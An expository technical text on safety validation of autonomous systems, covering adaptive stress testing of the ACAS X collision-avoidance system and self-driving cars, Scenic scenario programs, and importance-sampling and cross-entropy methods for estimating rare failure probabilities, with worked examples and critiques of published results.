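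Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences. Most of its runs explore branches that have produced high rewards, but the search also gives a bonus to branches it has seldom tried. It needs to control only the simulator's random seeds, so it can test software whose internal state is hidden.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. Tree search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 runs per encounter, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000 runs per encounter. Random sampling found none when given the same computing time as tree search on two-aircraft encounters. Where tree search found no near collision, they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed it.

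The 18% is the search's success rate, because an adversary chose the pilots' manoeuvres. In almost 6 million simulated encounters without an adversary, a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000. The failures were more useful to the developers than the percentage. In some three-aircraft encounters, for example, conflicting messages led the system to give all three pilots the same climb rate, so the aircraft drew closer horizontally without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

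A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters in which only one fails. Out of 2,700 starting positions, it found 10 that could lead to a failure of ACAS X but not of its predecessor, TCAS, and 22 that could lead to the reverse. Developers can use the same comparison to check whether a new version of a program has introduced faults.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The search controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors, and it found collisions in all three set-ups. In two of them the pedestrian was to blame, so the designer had nothing to fix in the car. In the third, the car ignored a pedestrian until he stepped off the kerb, and the fix was to make it look beyond the edge of the road.

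The search returned the other two crashes because the specification counted every collision as a failure. Koren and colleagues propose counting only collisions the car is responsible for, which would require a formal definition of blame. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that every such definition rests on subjective judgements.

Koren and colleagues also compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances. They report that the network needed less than 1% as many simulation steps, but their figure for tree search is the total over 100 runs. A single run of tree search took an average of about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps to find a collision in the three set-ups, while the network took 0.8 million, 0.8 million and 1 million steps to converge. The network was therefore faster in the first and third set-ups and far slower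 in the second, though it found likelier collisions in all three.

### Failures that give no warning

Some failures are binary, such as a program crash, and a successful run may not show how close it came to failing. Without that information, a search does no better than random sampling until it finds its first failure.

A reward for likely disturbances can make failures even harder to find, because it draws the search toward ordinary behaviour, where a mature system seldom fails. Koren and Kochenderfer tested this at the same kind of pedestrian crossing in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020). When the reward included the distance between car and pedestrian, all three of their search methods found collisions quickly.

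They then removed the distance from the reward. They also moved the pedestrian's starting point back from 4 to 6 metres, so that ordinary walking no longer led to a collision. Deep reinforcement learning found no collision in 100 rounds of training, while the other two methods still did. Halving the time step doubled the number of decisions in a run to 100, and tree search then failed as well.

Only go-explore still found collisions. This method keeps a list of the points it has reached, returns to one of them by replaying the same disturbances, and explores further from there. This lets it build on partial progress without a measure of how near a failure is. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the distance, because the starting point changed at the same time.

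A tester can sometimes avoid the problem by scoring a quantity that determines the yes-or-no result. For example, if a detector reports a cone only when its confidence exceeds 50%, the tester can use the confidence to find images where the detector nearly missed the cone.

### Two tests with Scenic

A specialised scenario program can reveal a weakness without any search. Fremont and colleagues trained SqueezeDet, a neural network that finds cars in images, on 4,000 pictures from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The Scenic programs that generated the pictures placed one to four cars on the road at any hour and in any of the game's weather. Two narrower sets of programs fixed the time and weather, one at noon in sunshine and the other at midnight in rain.

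Precision is the share of the detector's reports that match a real car. Recall is the share of real cars that it reports.

| Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Any hour and weather | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rain | 72.8% | 92.8% |

In sunshine, about 14 of every 100 reports matched no car, compared with 27 on a rainy night. The share of missed cars rose much less, from 5.7% to 7.2%. Bad conditions therefore mainly added false reports, which might make a car brake unnecessarily. The test can't separate the effect of darkness from that of rain, because the two changed together. It also can't show whether the errors would cause accidents, because the reports weren't used to drive a car.

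The second experiment tested a complete driving loop in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The agent turned right at a junction just as its light went green, while another car ran the red light across its path. Fremont and colleagues varied the junction, the other car's speed (5 to 12 metres per second), and the distance between the two cars when the light changed (10 to 30 metres). The specification was the 5-metre rule. The agent had a planner and a controller but no perception component, so its failures could not come from overlooking the other car.

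In 2,000 runs on each of two maps, the agent broke the rule about 21% of the time on one map and 17% on the other. The distance at which the light changed mattered most, and most failures occurred when it was between 15 and 25 metres. At the worst junctions, which had four-lane roads and a turning radius of about 6.5 metres, the two cars often merged into the same lane at the same time.

These percentages are failure rates within the scenario, not estimates of how often the agent would fail on real roads. Someone ran a red light in every run, and the ranges for speed and distance were chosen for the experiment rather than taken from traffic records. Distances from 15 to 25 metres make up half the permitted range. If all the failures had occurred at those distances, drawing only from them would have raised the failure rate from 21% to 42%, and excluding them would have lowered it to zero,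 without any change to the agent. The difference between the two maps is about three times its standard error if the runs were independent, but it probably reflects their different mixes of junctions. A breach of the rule is also not necessarily a crash, since cars in neighbouring lanes often pass within 5 metres of each other.

### Which failure to fix first

Falsification can begin before anyone has measured how often drivers run red lights, and a single failing run proves that the system can break its specification in the simulator. Engineers can replay that run as often as they like. An improbable failure may also point to a common fault. For example, orange cars seldom stand behind traffic cones, but a network that fails to detect cones in front of an orange car may also miss them against other orange backgrounds.

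O'Kelly and colleagues object that falsification doesn't indicate how likely a failure is, which they consider essential for deciding what to correct. Robustness can't provide this information, because it measures how badly a run broke the rule.

Adaptive stress testing partly answers the objection, but it ranks individual runs rather than kinds of failure. Suppose one kind of failure can happen in only one way, with a probability of 1 in a million, and another can happen in a million ways, each with a probability of 1 in a billion. The search will rank the first higher, although the second is 1,000 times as common overall. The ranking also depends on the accuracy of the model of the disturbances. Lee and colleagues note that some of the sudden manoeuvres in their results are even rarer in reality than in their model, because real pilots receive an early traffic alert that the simulator left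 out.

To rank kinds of failure, a tester has to add up the probability of all the runs of each kind. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for making the failure probability the main target because estimating it also produces individual failures and identifies the most likely one. However, estimation requires the tester to first supply an operating distribution, which falsification does not need.

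## Conditioning on failure and importance sampling

A scenario program supplies the operating distribution that estimation needs, and one added condition turns the same program into a description of the failures. In outline, the condition is

```
require safety_score(run) <= threshold
```

A tester would normally avoid requirements that involve the tested car, because they can discard the failures. This one discards everything else. Let x stand for all the random choices that determine a run, and let I(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. With the condition in place, the program assigns each x the probability

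P0(x) I(x) / p, where p is the sum of P0(x) I(x) over all x.

This is the failure distribution, and the normalising constant p, which makes the distribution sum to one, is the failure probability. For continuous quantities such as speeds, the sum becomes an integral.

A condition on what happened in a run is called an observation, and working out the resulting distribution is called inference. Fremont and colleagues point out that sampling scenes from a Scenic program is closely related to inference in languages with observations. General-purpose inference software could therefore, in principle, give a tester both a set of typical failures and their frequency.

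### Why ordinary inference struggles

The simplest inference method is rejection sampling, which Scenic already uses. If failures occur with probability p, finding one takes 1/p simulations on average, as many as with naive Monte Carlo. Scenic's pruning can't reduce this number, because the map doesn't show where the tested car will crash.

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one run and repeatedly makes small random changes to it. In the basic version, it rejects any change that leads to a successful run. It accepts other changes with a probability that depends on how likely the new run is compared with the old one. Over many steps, the chain visits each failure in proportion to its probability.

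The chain needs a failing run to start from, and, as in falsification, a pass-or-fail condition alone doesn't help find one. The chain may then stay near that first failure indefinitely, because small changes seldom cross the successful runs that separate one kind of failure from another. The chain also doesn't give the value of p, because its acceptance rule uses only the ratio of two probabilities, and p cancels out.

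Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, made failures easier to find by using the system's internals instead of treating it as a black box. They wrote three simulated systems as programs in Turing, a probabilistic programming language, and conditioned them on failure. They then softened the condition with a bell-shaped penalty on the distance to failure, so that a run that nearly fails scores better than one that succeeds easily. Their sampler used derivatives computed through both the simulator and the controller to determine how to change each disturbance to bring the run closer to failure.

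In one test, a neural network balanced a pendulum against random pushes. A sampler that used derivatives drew 10,000 runs, 98% of which were failures. Plain Monte Carlo found 30 failures in 10,000 runs, and a particle method found 2. Only the plain Monte Carlo figure, 0.3%, estimates how often the pendulum falls. The 98% measures how well the derivative-based sampler concentrates on failures.

Delecki and colleagues ran many chains from different starting points to find different kinds of failure. The pendulum could fall in either direction, and falls in one direction were typically much more probable. If no chain crosses between two kinds of failure, the share of each kind in the results depends on where the chains started rather than on how probable that kind is. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) also uses derivatives to sample several failures. Both approaches work only if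 software can compute derivatives of the simulator and the tested system.

Particle methods run many simulations in parallel, periodically copying those that seem likely to fail and dropping the rest. Unlike a Markov chain, they can estimate p, but they need a way to tell which simulations are likely to fail before they end. If the only information is whether a finished run failed, nothing distinguishes the simulations until then. With 1,000 particles and a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, there is then a 99% chance that none fails and the estimate is zero.

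### Sampling from a different distribution

Importance sampling can estimate p without derivatives. The tester draws runs from a proposal distribution q that makes failures common, then corrects for the change. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ P0(x) I(x) = Σ q(x) · [P0(x)/q(x)] · I(x).

The ratio w(x) = P0(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. The right-hand side is now an average over runs drawn from q, in which a failing run counts as w(x) and a successful run as zero. The tester can therefore draw N runs from q and compute

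p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ).

If the proposal makes a particular failure a thousand times more common, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

If q gives some probability to every failure that can occur under P0, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is p. The proposal may leave out successful runs, because they add nothing to the sum.

The closed-lane example was a simple case of importance sampling. A program that puts a closed lane in every run gives each failure a weight of 1/10,000, the frequency of closed lanes. But the estimate leaves out every failure on trips without a closed lane, because the program never generates such trips.

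The weight depends only on the random choices whose probabilities the tester changed. The simulator and the driving software respond to a given situation in the same way whichever distribution it was drawn from, so their part of the probability cancels out of the weight. The tester can therefore compute the weight without knowing how the tested system works internally.

The best proposal is the failure distribution, q*(x) = P0(x) I(x)/p. Every run drawn from it fails and has a weight of exactly p, so a single run estimates p without error. *Target–Aware Bayesian Inference* (Rainforth, Goliński and colleagues, 2020) gives the short proof. The tester can't use this proposal because calculating the weights requires p, which is unknown. A Markov chain can draw runs from q* without knowing p, but it can't supply their weights.

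### Scarce failures and uneven weights

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models, gives a formula that separates the two ways practical proposals fall short of q*. Let r be the probability that a run drawn from q fails. The average weight of a failing run is then p/r, since r times that average must equal p. χ² is the variance of these weights after each is divided by p/r, which makes their average 1.

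The average squared contribution of a run is r · (p/r)² · (1 + χ²). Subtracting p² gives the variance, and dividing by p² gives the relative variance of a single run:

(1 − r)/r + χ²/r.

Dividing this quantity by N and taking the square root gives the relative error of the estimate. The first term measures how scarce failures are under the proposal, and it is zero when every run fails. The second measures how much the failures' weights vary, and it is zero when the proposal makes every failure more common by the same factor. In naive Monte Carlo all the weights equal 1, so the second term is zero and the first is (1 − p)/p, as before.

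Suppose a run depends on a single quantity X, such as the rescaled strength of a gust of wind. X follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the run fails when X exceeds 4. The failure probability is 3.17 in 100,000, so naive Monte Carlo needs about 3.2 million draws for a relative error of 10%.

If the proposal is the same bell curve shifted to centre c, the weight of a draw X is exp(c²/2 − cX), and the average squared contribution is exp(c²) times the chance that a standard normal exceeds 4 + c. With c = 4, the relative variance is 4.51, so reaching a 10% error takes 4.51/0.01, or about 450 draws.

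| Centre of the proposal | Share of draws that fail | Scarcity term | Unevenness term | Draws for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0.003% | 31,600 | 0 | 3,200,000 |
| 3 | 16% | 5.3 | 4.0 | 930 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.0 | 3.5 | 450 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.2 | 6.9 | 710 |
| 6 | 98% | 0.02 | 31.7 | 3,200 |

Moving the proposal's centre from 4 to 6 makes almost every draw a failure, but the tester needs seven times as many draws. Most real failures lie just above 4. A proposal centred at 6 seldom produces these, and those it does produce have very large weights. The centre need not be exact, since 3 and 5 both work well. *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, a tutorial chapter, likewise notes that approximate knowledge of the most likely failure may be enough.

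Simulated drives involve many more random choices, and when the choices are independent, a run's weight is the product of the ratios for each choice. Suppose the run also contains 100 independent standard normal quantities that have no effect on the failure, such as the accelerations of a pedestrian on the far pavement. If the proposal shifts each of them by just 0.3, each shift multiplies the average squared contribution by exp(0.09), and all 100 together multiply it by exp(9), or about 8,100. The number of draws needed rises from 450 to about 4.5 million, which is more than naive Monte Carlo would need. A proposal should therefore not change the distributions of quantities that don't affect the failure.

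### Failures that the proposal misses

Now suppose the run also fails when X is below −4. By symmetry, the failure probability doubles to 6.33 in 100,000. A tester who doesn't know about the second kind of failure keeps the proposal centred at 4 and makes 450 draws. The estimate is about 3.2 in 100,000, half what it should be, with an apparent relative error of 10%. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 3.8 in 100,000, well below the true value.

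The estimator is still unbiased, because the proposal gives the second kind of failure a positive probability. That probability is about 6 in 10^16 per draw, so the chance of seeing such a failure in 450 draws is about 3 in 10 trillion. If one did appear, its weight would be at least 26 billion, and the tester would estimate the failure probability at nearly 60 million. The average over all possible repetitions is correct only because these huge estimates balance the ones that are too low. To get a true relative error of 10%, the tester would need about 10^17 draws from this proposal, compared with 1.6 million from the operating distribution.

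This fault, in which the proposal gives some failures far too little probability, is called under-coverage. It is easy to fix once the tester knows where the missing failures are. For each draw, the tester centres the proposal at 4 or −4 with equal probability, and computes the weight using the density of the equal mixture of the two curves. About 450 draws again give a relative error of 10%, this time around the right value. On the road, however, the second kind of failure might be a combination of low sun and wet tarmac that nobody has considered.

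Testers often check an importance-sampling estimate by computing its effective sample size, which measures how evenly the total weight is spread over the failing runs:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

Four failures with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one has a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size falls to 169/103, or about 1.6, because a single run dominates the estimate. In the normal-distribution example, 450 draws from the proposal centred at 4 produce about 225 failures, with an effective sample size of about 82.

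The effective sample size is still about 82 when X can also fail below −4, because the formula uses only the weights of the runs that the tester drew, which haven't changed. Yang and colleagues warn that failures absent from the sample can make the true unevenness of the weights arbitrarily large while the observed effective sample size stays high. A high value therefore doesn't show that the proposal covers every kind of failure, although a low value is good evidence of a poor proposal. Drawing from the operating distribution would eventually reveal the missing failures, but the first one below −4 would take about 32,000 draws on average.

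### Inference aimed at one number

Scenario programs with requirements raise a further difficulty. The operating distribution is then P0(x) = g(x)/a for the scenes that meet the requirements, where a is the probability that they hold, and the tester seldom knows a exactly. A common solution is to leave a out of the weights and divide by their sum:

p̂ = Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ), with w(x) = g(x)/q(x) if x meets the requirements and 0 otherwise.

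The unknown a cancels from this self-normalised estimate, but the same runs now have to include enough failures to estimate the numerator and represent ordinary runs fairly enough to estimate the denominator. If every run drawn from q is a failure, the two sums are equal and the estimate is 100%, whatever the true value.

Rainforth and colleagues show that no choice of proposal can reduce the error of a self-normalised estimate below a certain minimum. For a rare failure, the best proposal produces failures in half its N draws, and even then the relative error is about 2/√N. An error of 10% therefore takes at least 400 runs. Testers seldom get near this limit because the best proposal depends on the unknown p.

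Target-aware Bayesian inference avoids the limit by estimating the numerator and denominator separately, each with its own proposal. The general method uses three estimates because it splits the target quantity into positive and negative parts. A failure indicator is never negative, so two are enough here. With ideal proposals, one draw makes each estimate exact. Separate estimates suit scenario programs well when the requirements concern only the starting scene, because the tester can then estimate a by generating scenes without simulating them and spend nearly all the computing time on failures.

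Rainforth and colleagues expect the largest gains when the quantity of interest depends on runs that are unusual under the original distribution, as it does for rare failures. When ordinary runs matter just as much, separate estimates may do worse than a self-normalised estimate, because errors in the latter's numerator and denominator tend to cancel.

*Expectation Programming* (Reichelt, Goliński and colleagues, 2021) automated the method in Turing. The user writes an ordinary program that returns the quantity of interest. The software produces modified copies, one of which multiplies the probability of each execution by the returned value. Dividing that copy's normalising constant by the original program's gives the average the user wants. If the program returns 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, that average is the failure probability.

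Turing's existing methods for estimating normalising constants sampled from the program's original distribution, so they couldn't concentrate samples on the executions that mattered. Reichelt and colleagues therefore added annealed importance sampling, which moves each sample toward the target distribution through a series of intermediate distributions.

One of their tests used a statistical model of radon, a radioactive gas, in homes across several counties. They asked how likely it was that every home had a level below 4 picocuries per litre. They ran each method ten times with a comparable amount of computation.

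| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation programming | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Annealed importance sampling, not target-aware | 0.12 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.30 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 25 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The Markov chain estimate is lower than the first by a factor of nearly five billion. Its standard deviation is 3.2 times its average, the ratio that results when one run in ten contributes almost the whole total. The chains evidently almost never reached the part of the distribution that mattered.

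The true value is unknown, so Reichelt and colleagues judged the methods by their effective sample sizes and by how closely repeated runs agreed. Expectation programming did far better on both measures, which is strong evidence that the other two estimates are poor. However, neither measure could detect a region that all ten runs had missed. In another test, where they could calculate the exact answer, expectation programming also had the smallest error.

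The radon test used a smooth curve in place of the sharp limit of 4 picocuries because its sampler needed derivatives. A driving test would need a similar change, because scoring every successful run 0 would give the sampler no guidance toward failures.

### Finding failures by analysing the code

A tester with access to the program's code can sometimes work out where the failures are before drawing any samples. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of numbers and records the conditions an input must meet to follow each path through the code. *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (Luo, Filieri and Zhou, 2020) illustrates this with a simplified safety monitor for an autopilot. The monitor calls a supervisor if the altitude is above 9,000, or if the altitude is at or below 9,000 and an obstacle is within a distance of 1. These two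 path conditions can't both hold, so the tester can estimate the probability of each and add them.

Their method, SYMPAIS, uses the path conditions to build a proposal:

1. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities, finds inputs that meet a path condition.
2. Markov chains start from these inputs and explore the region where the condition holds.
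3. The method places a bell curve at the current position of each chain, and the mixture of all the curves becomes the proposal.
4. It draws samples from the mixture and weights them by the ratio of the original density to the mixture's density. It then repeats from step 2.

The chains find the likely parts of the region, and the weighted samples provide an estimate of p, which the chains alone could not. The solver finds a first failure, and it also reduces the risk of under-coverage if it supplies starting points spread across the region. In one example with two equally probable parts in the target region, most samples still came from one part after 100 rounds when all the chains started from a single solution. With varied starting points, the proposal covered both parts.

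Luo and colleagues compared SYMPAIS with plain Monte Carlo, giving each method a million samples. In one test, the input was eight independent standard normal variables, and the event was that they fell within a distance of 1 of the point where all eight equal 1. This event has a probability of about 4.7 in 100,000, so plain Monte Carlo would see it about 47 times and have a typical error of 15%. SYMPAIS reached plain Monte Carlo's final accuracy with less than 5% of the samples. It reached the final accuracy of qCoral, an earlier method, with less than 10% of the samples qCoral used. qCoral divides the input space into boxes, which works well with a few inputs but becomes much less effective as the number of inputs grows.

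Luo and colleagues warn that importance sampling can be dangerous if the proposal misses part of the failure distribution. Their varied starting points reduce this risk but don't remove it. The method also requires path conditions simple enough for a solver to handle. They tested it on a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, that had one hidden layer of five neurons. Each neuron can be on or off, so there are 32 possible patterns, each with its own path condition. A layer of 50 neurons would have about 10^15 patterns.

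Networks that process camera images have far more neurons than that, and their inputs come from a simulator whose code adds further conditions. A tester who can neither analyse nor differentiate such a system has to use the scores of earlier runs to decide where to centre the proposal distribution.

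## Learning where to sample

The cross-entropy method, which VerifAI uses for falsification, does this step by step. With importance weights, it can also estimate how often a system fails:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, starting with the operating distribution.
2. Rank the runs by safety score and treat the worst fraction, ρ, as provisional failures. The highest score among them is the provisional threshold.
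3. Give each provisional failure its importance weight, P0(x)/q(x).
4. Refit the proposal to the weighted provisional failures.
5. Repeat from step 1. The provisional threshold falls as the batches become more dangerous, and the tester holds it at the real threshold γ once it gets there.
6. Draw fresh runs from the final proposal and compute the importance-sampling estimate from them.

### The method by hand

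In the earlier example of the gust of wind, failure occurs when X exceeds 4. The proposal is still a bell curve with standard deviation 1, but the method now has to learn its centre. Each batch has ten runs and ρ is 20%, so the two strongest gusts in each batch count as provisional failures.

The first batch of gusts might be −1.3, −0.8, −0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.8. None is close to 4. The two strongest, 1.2 and 1.8, both have a weight of 1 because they came from the operating distribution. Their average, 1.5, becomes the new centre.

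To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the second batch falls at the same distances from its centre. The two strongest gusts are then 2.7 and 3.3. Their weights, exp(1.125 − 1.5X), are 0.054 and 0.022, so the new centre is

(0.054 × 2.7 + 0.022 × 3.3) / (0.054 + 0.022) = 2.87.

An unweighted average would have put the centre at 3.0. The weights lower it because a gust of 2.7 is more common in reality than one of 3.3.

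| Batch | Centre | Two strongest gusts | Weights | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 and 1.8 | 1 and 1 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.7 and 3.3 | 0.054 and 0.022 | 2.87 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 4.07 and 4.67 | 0.00051 and 0.00009 | 4.16 |

The third batch contains two real failures, and the centre moves to 4.16. With unlimited runs it would settle at 4.23, the average strength of the gusts that cause failures. About 450 fresh draws then give a 10% error, as with a centre of 4. In practice, batches have to be much larger than ten, because otherwise every unusual draw would shift the centre sharply.

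The refit in step 4 chooses the proposal that gives the provisional failures the highest weighted average log-probability. This approximately minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the failure distribution q* to the proposal q, which is the sum of q*(x) log(q*(x)/q(x)). The divergence becomes very large when q gives a failure almost no probability. The refit therefore penalises under-coverage, but only for failures that appear in the batch.

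The method can miss a failure region, as the same ten draws show. Suppose that the run also fails when X is below −4, so that the score is 4 − |X|. The worst two runs in the first batch are now 1.8 and −1.3, and the centre moves to 0.25. The second batch then runs from −1.05 to 2.05, and its worst two runs are 1.45 and 2.05. The centre moves to 1.73, and after that no negative draw is ever a provisional failure. The method ends near 4, as before, so the estimate leaves out the failures below −4 and is half what it should be.

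### Six cars on Interstate 80

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the method to a car driving about 2 kilometres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, among five other vehicles. They tested two driving programs. One was a neural network trained to imitate drivers, with lidar (laser range measurements) as its main input. The other used lidar to control its speed and steered with a neural network that received camera images rendered by a game engine.

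O'Kelly and colleagues modelled the other vehicles' behaviour on videos of real traffic on the same road. They used generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains one network to drive simulated cars and a second to distinguish that driving from the recorded driving. The first network is trained to make the second misclassify its driving as real. They trained several such driving networks and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the networks' last layer, so that each draw from the distribution gives a slightly different driving style. They counted about 500 random quantities in each run, including the starting positions, angles and speeds.

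Shifting that many quantities freely would make the importance weights very uneven, so they let the average of each network weight move by at most 0.01 and limited how far the starting conditions could change. The limit on the network weights also kept the drivers' behavior reasonably human. They set ρ to 1%.

The learned proposal moved the other vehicles to box in the tested car and raised the speed of the vehicles behind it by 20%. It also halved the variance of the starting conditions and made the drivers change lanes and brake hard more often. An engineer can learn from these changes before computing any probability.

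Overall, O'Kelly and colleagues report 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as naive sampling. For the lidar program they could check the estimates against a baseline of 1.3 million naive runs. The table gives estimated failures per 100,000 runs, with standard errors:

| Threshold (seconds) | Naive, 1.3 million runs | Learned proposal, 100,000 runs | Naive, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.24 ± 0.31 | 1.98 ± 0.89 | 2.0 ± 1.4 |
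| 0.15 | 8.06 ± 0.79 | 6.6 ± 1.5 | 10.0 ± 3.2 |
| 0.19 | 133 ± 3.2 | 108 ± 9.5 | 132 ± 11.5 |
| 0.20 | 186 ± 3.8 | 164 ± 14 | 185 ± 13.6 |

With equal numbers of runs, the learned proposal has the smaller standard error at the first three thresholds but not at 0.20. Its variance at those three thresholds is 2.5, 4.4 and 1.5 times smaller, which is a useful but modest gain. Judging by the precision it achieved at 0.14 seconds, the learned proposal would still need about 2 million runs there to reach an error of 10%.

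The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 runs (100 iterations of 5,000) that the method used for learning before the 100,000 in the table. Naive sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a smaller standard error at every threshold. For the camera-based program, whose simulations ran about 15 times slower, learning took only 20 iterations of 1,000 runs, and O'Kelly and colleagues saw similar behaviour with as few as 100 runs per iteration.

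### The gap at 0.19 seconds

At a threshold of 0.19, the learned proposal gives 108 failures per 100,000 runs and the baseline gives 133. The difference is 25, with a standard error of √(9.5² + 3.2²), or about 10. If both standard errors are right, chance alone would produce a gap of 2.5 standard errors or more about once in 80 comparisons. Chance could explain the gap, but one this large would be fairly unusual even among the table's four comparisons.

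The other likely explanation is under-coverage. O'Kelly and colleagues trained the proposal for a threshold of 0.14, and failures at 0.19 are about 100 times as common. The proposal concentrated on the most extreme 1% of these failures, and the other 99% may include kinds of crash that it seldom produces. Frontal crashes may be one such kind, since they score higher than sideswipes at the same closing speed. If the proposal sampled such crashes too rarely, both the estimate and its standard error would usually be too small.

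The results for the camera-based program look similar. With 50,000 runs each, the learned proposal gives a lower estimate than naive sampling at all four thresholds. At 0.24 seconds, the learned proposal gives 19.0 ± 3.1 per 100,000 and naive sampling gives 43.2 ± 9.0, again about 2.5 standard errors apart. O'Kelly and colleagues describe their estimator as better calibrated here, but they had no large baseline for this program, and we can't tell from a smaller standard error which estimate is closer to the truth. The thresholds share the same runs, so the four lower estimates aren't independent evidence.

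A tester with a large naive baseline can check for under-coverage. The 1.3 million baseline runs include about 1,700 that score 0.19 or less. The tester can compute their weights under the learned proposal without new simulations, and a few enormous weights would show which kinds of failure the proposal samples too rarely.

### Changing one driver at one moment

O'Kelly and colleagues changed the other drivers' behaviour throughout the run. Most of those changes can't matter, because for most of a drive no single manoeuvre by another car would cause a crash. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) changes the other vehicles' behaviour only at critical moments. At each step, a formula estimates the chance of a crash within the next second or so. When that chance is significant, the formula selects one other vehicle and one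 dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. A neural network then sets the probability that the vehicle carries it out.

Suppose a driver would naturally cut in with probability 0.001 at a critical moment, and the network raises this to 0.2. If the driver cuts in, the run's weight is multiplied by 0.001/0.2, or 0.005. If not, it is multiplied by 0.999/0.8, or about 1.25. A 20-second run with eight other cars and ten steps per second contains 1,600 choices, but the 1,599 that keep their natural probabilities each contribute a factor of 1, so the weight stays manageable however long the drive is. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, had already shown that such sparse changes are useful, though they chose them with hand-written rules.

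The network is trained by reinforcement learning. The reward is zero for a run without a crash. For a crash, it is minus the product of two importance weights, one for the proposal being trained and one for the proposal that generated the run. Averaged over many runs, this product equals the average squared contribution to the estimate, which determines the estimate's variance. Maximising the average reward therefore minimises the variance.

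Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning has almost nothing to learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore delete the uncritical steps from the training data and join the critical ones together, which is what "dense" refers to. They tested the idea on the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible. They deleted 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of all steps. The network trained on the remaining data learned to raise the crash rate, while the same algorithm trained on the full data made no progress.

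When the network learned from runs generated by its own current proposal, the resulting estimates of the crash rate were too low. Crashes that the current proposal never produces are missing from the training data, so the network is not penalised for missing them. Its reward can even increase if it avoids crashes that would have large weights. Feng and colleagues prevented this by generating all the training data from a fixed proposal, which gave the dangerous manoeuvre a probability of 1% at critical moments.

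### What the acceleration consists of

In the basic experiment, a car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. Naive sampling needed 190 million runs for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%, while the learned traffic needed about 91,000, or 2,100 times fewer. For other highway layouts and distances up to 25 kilometres, the factor ranged from 940 to 2,300, and for a German roundabout it was about 2,400. These figures exclude training, which used a cluster of 500 processor cores, but the same learned traffic also made testing a second driving model about 1,000 times faster without retraining.

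Crashes became about 20,000 times more common, rising from 1.58 in 10 million runs to 3.2 in 1,000, but efficiency improved only a tenth as much. The formula that separates scarcity from uneven weights explains the difference. The relative variance of a single run is about 3,000, of which the scarcity of crashes accounts for only about 310 and uneven weights account for the rest.

Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million naive simulations and found that the crash rates, crash types and impact speeds agreed with those from the learned traffic, within the precision of the test. This is a much stronger check than most studies provide, but at the measured rate the naive runs contain only about 37 crashes. A kind of crash that makes up 5% of the total would appear about twice, which is too few to tell whether the learned traffic produced it often enough.

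The same paper reports tests with a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan. The other vehicles were virtual, and the car received their positions by radio, so the tests mainly examined its driving decisions rather than its perception. The estimates took 156 and 117 tests to reach the precision that naive sampling would have reached after 25 million and 21 million.

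Those ratios, of 160,000 and 180,000, are the source of the paper's headline figure of 100,000-fold acceleration. They are not directly comparable with the factor of about 2,000 in simulation. With the detailed traffic models, even the accelerated method would have needed around 10,000 laps, so Feng and colleagues replaced these models with simpler ones for the track. The crash rates from the track therefore describe how the car would fare among simplified drivers. (Errors in a learned traffic model would affect the simulated rates too.)

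### Covering several kinds of failure

Recent statistical work has focused on proposals that keep sampling every kind of failure as they learn. Researchers mostly test these proposals on standard reliability problems, such as short formulas and simple mechanical models, for which brute-force sampling can give the right answer.

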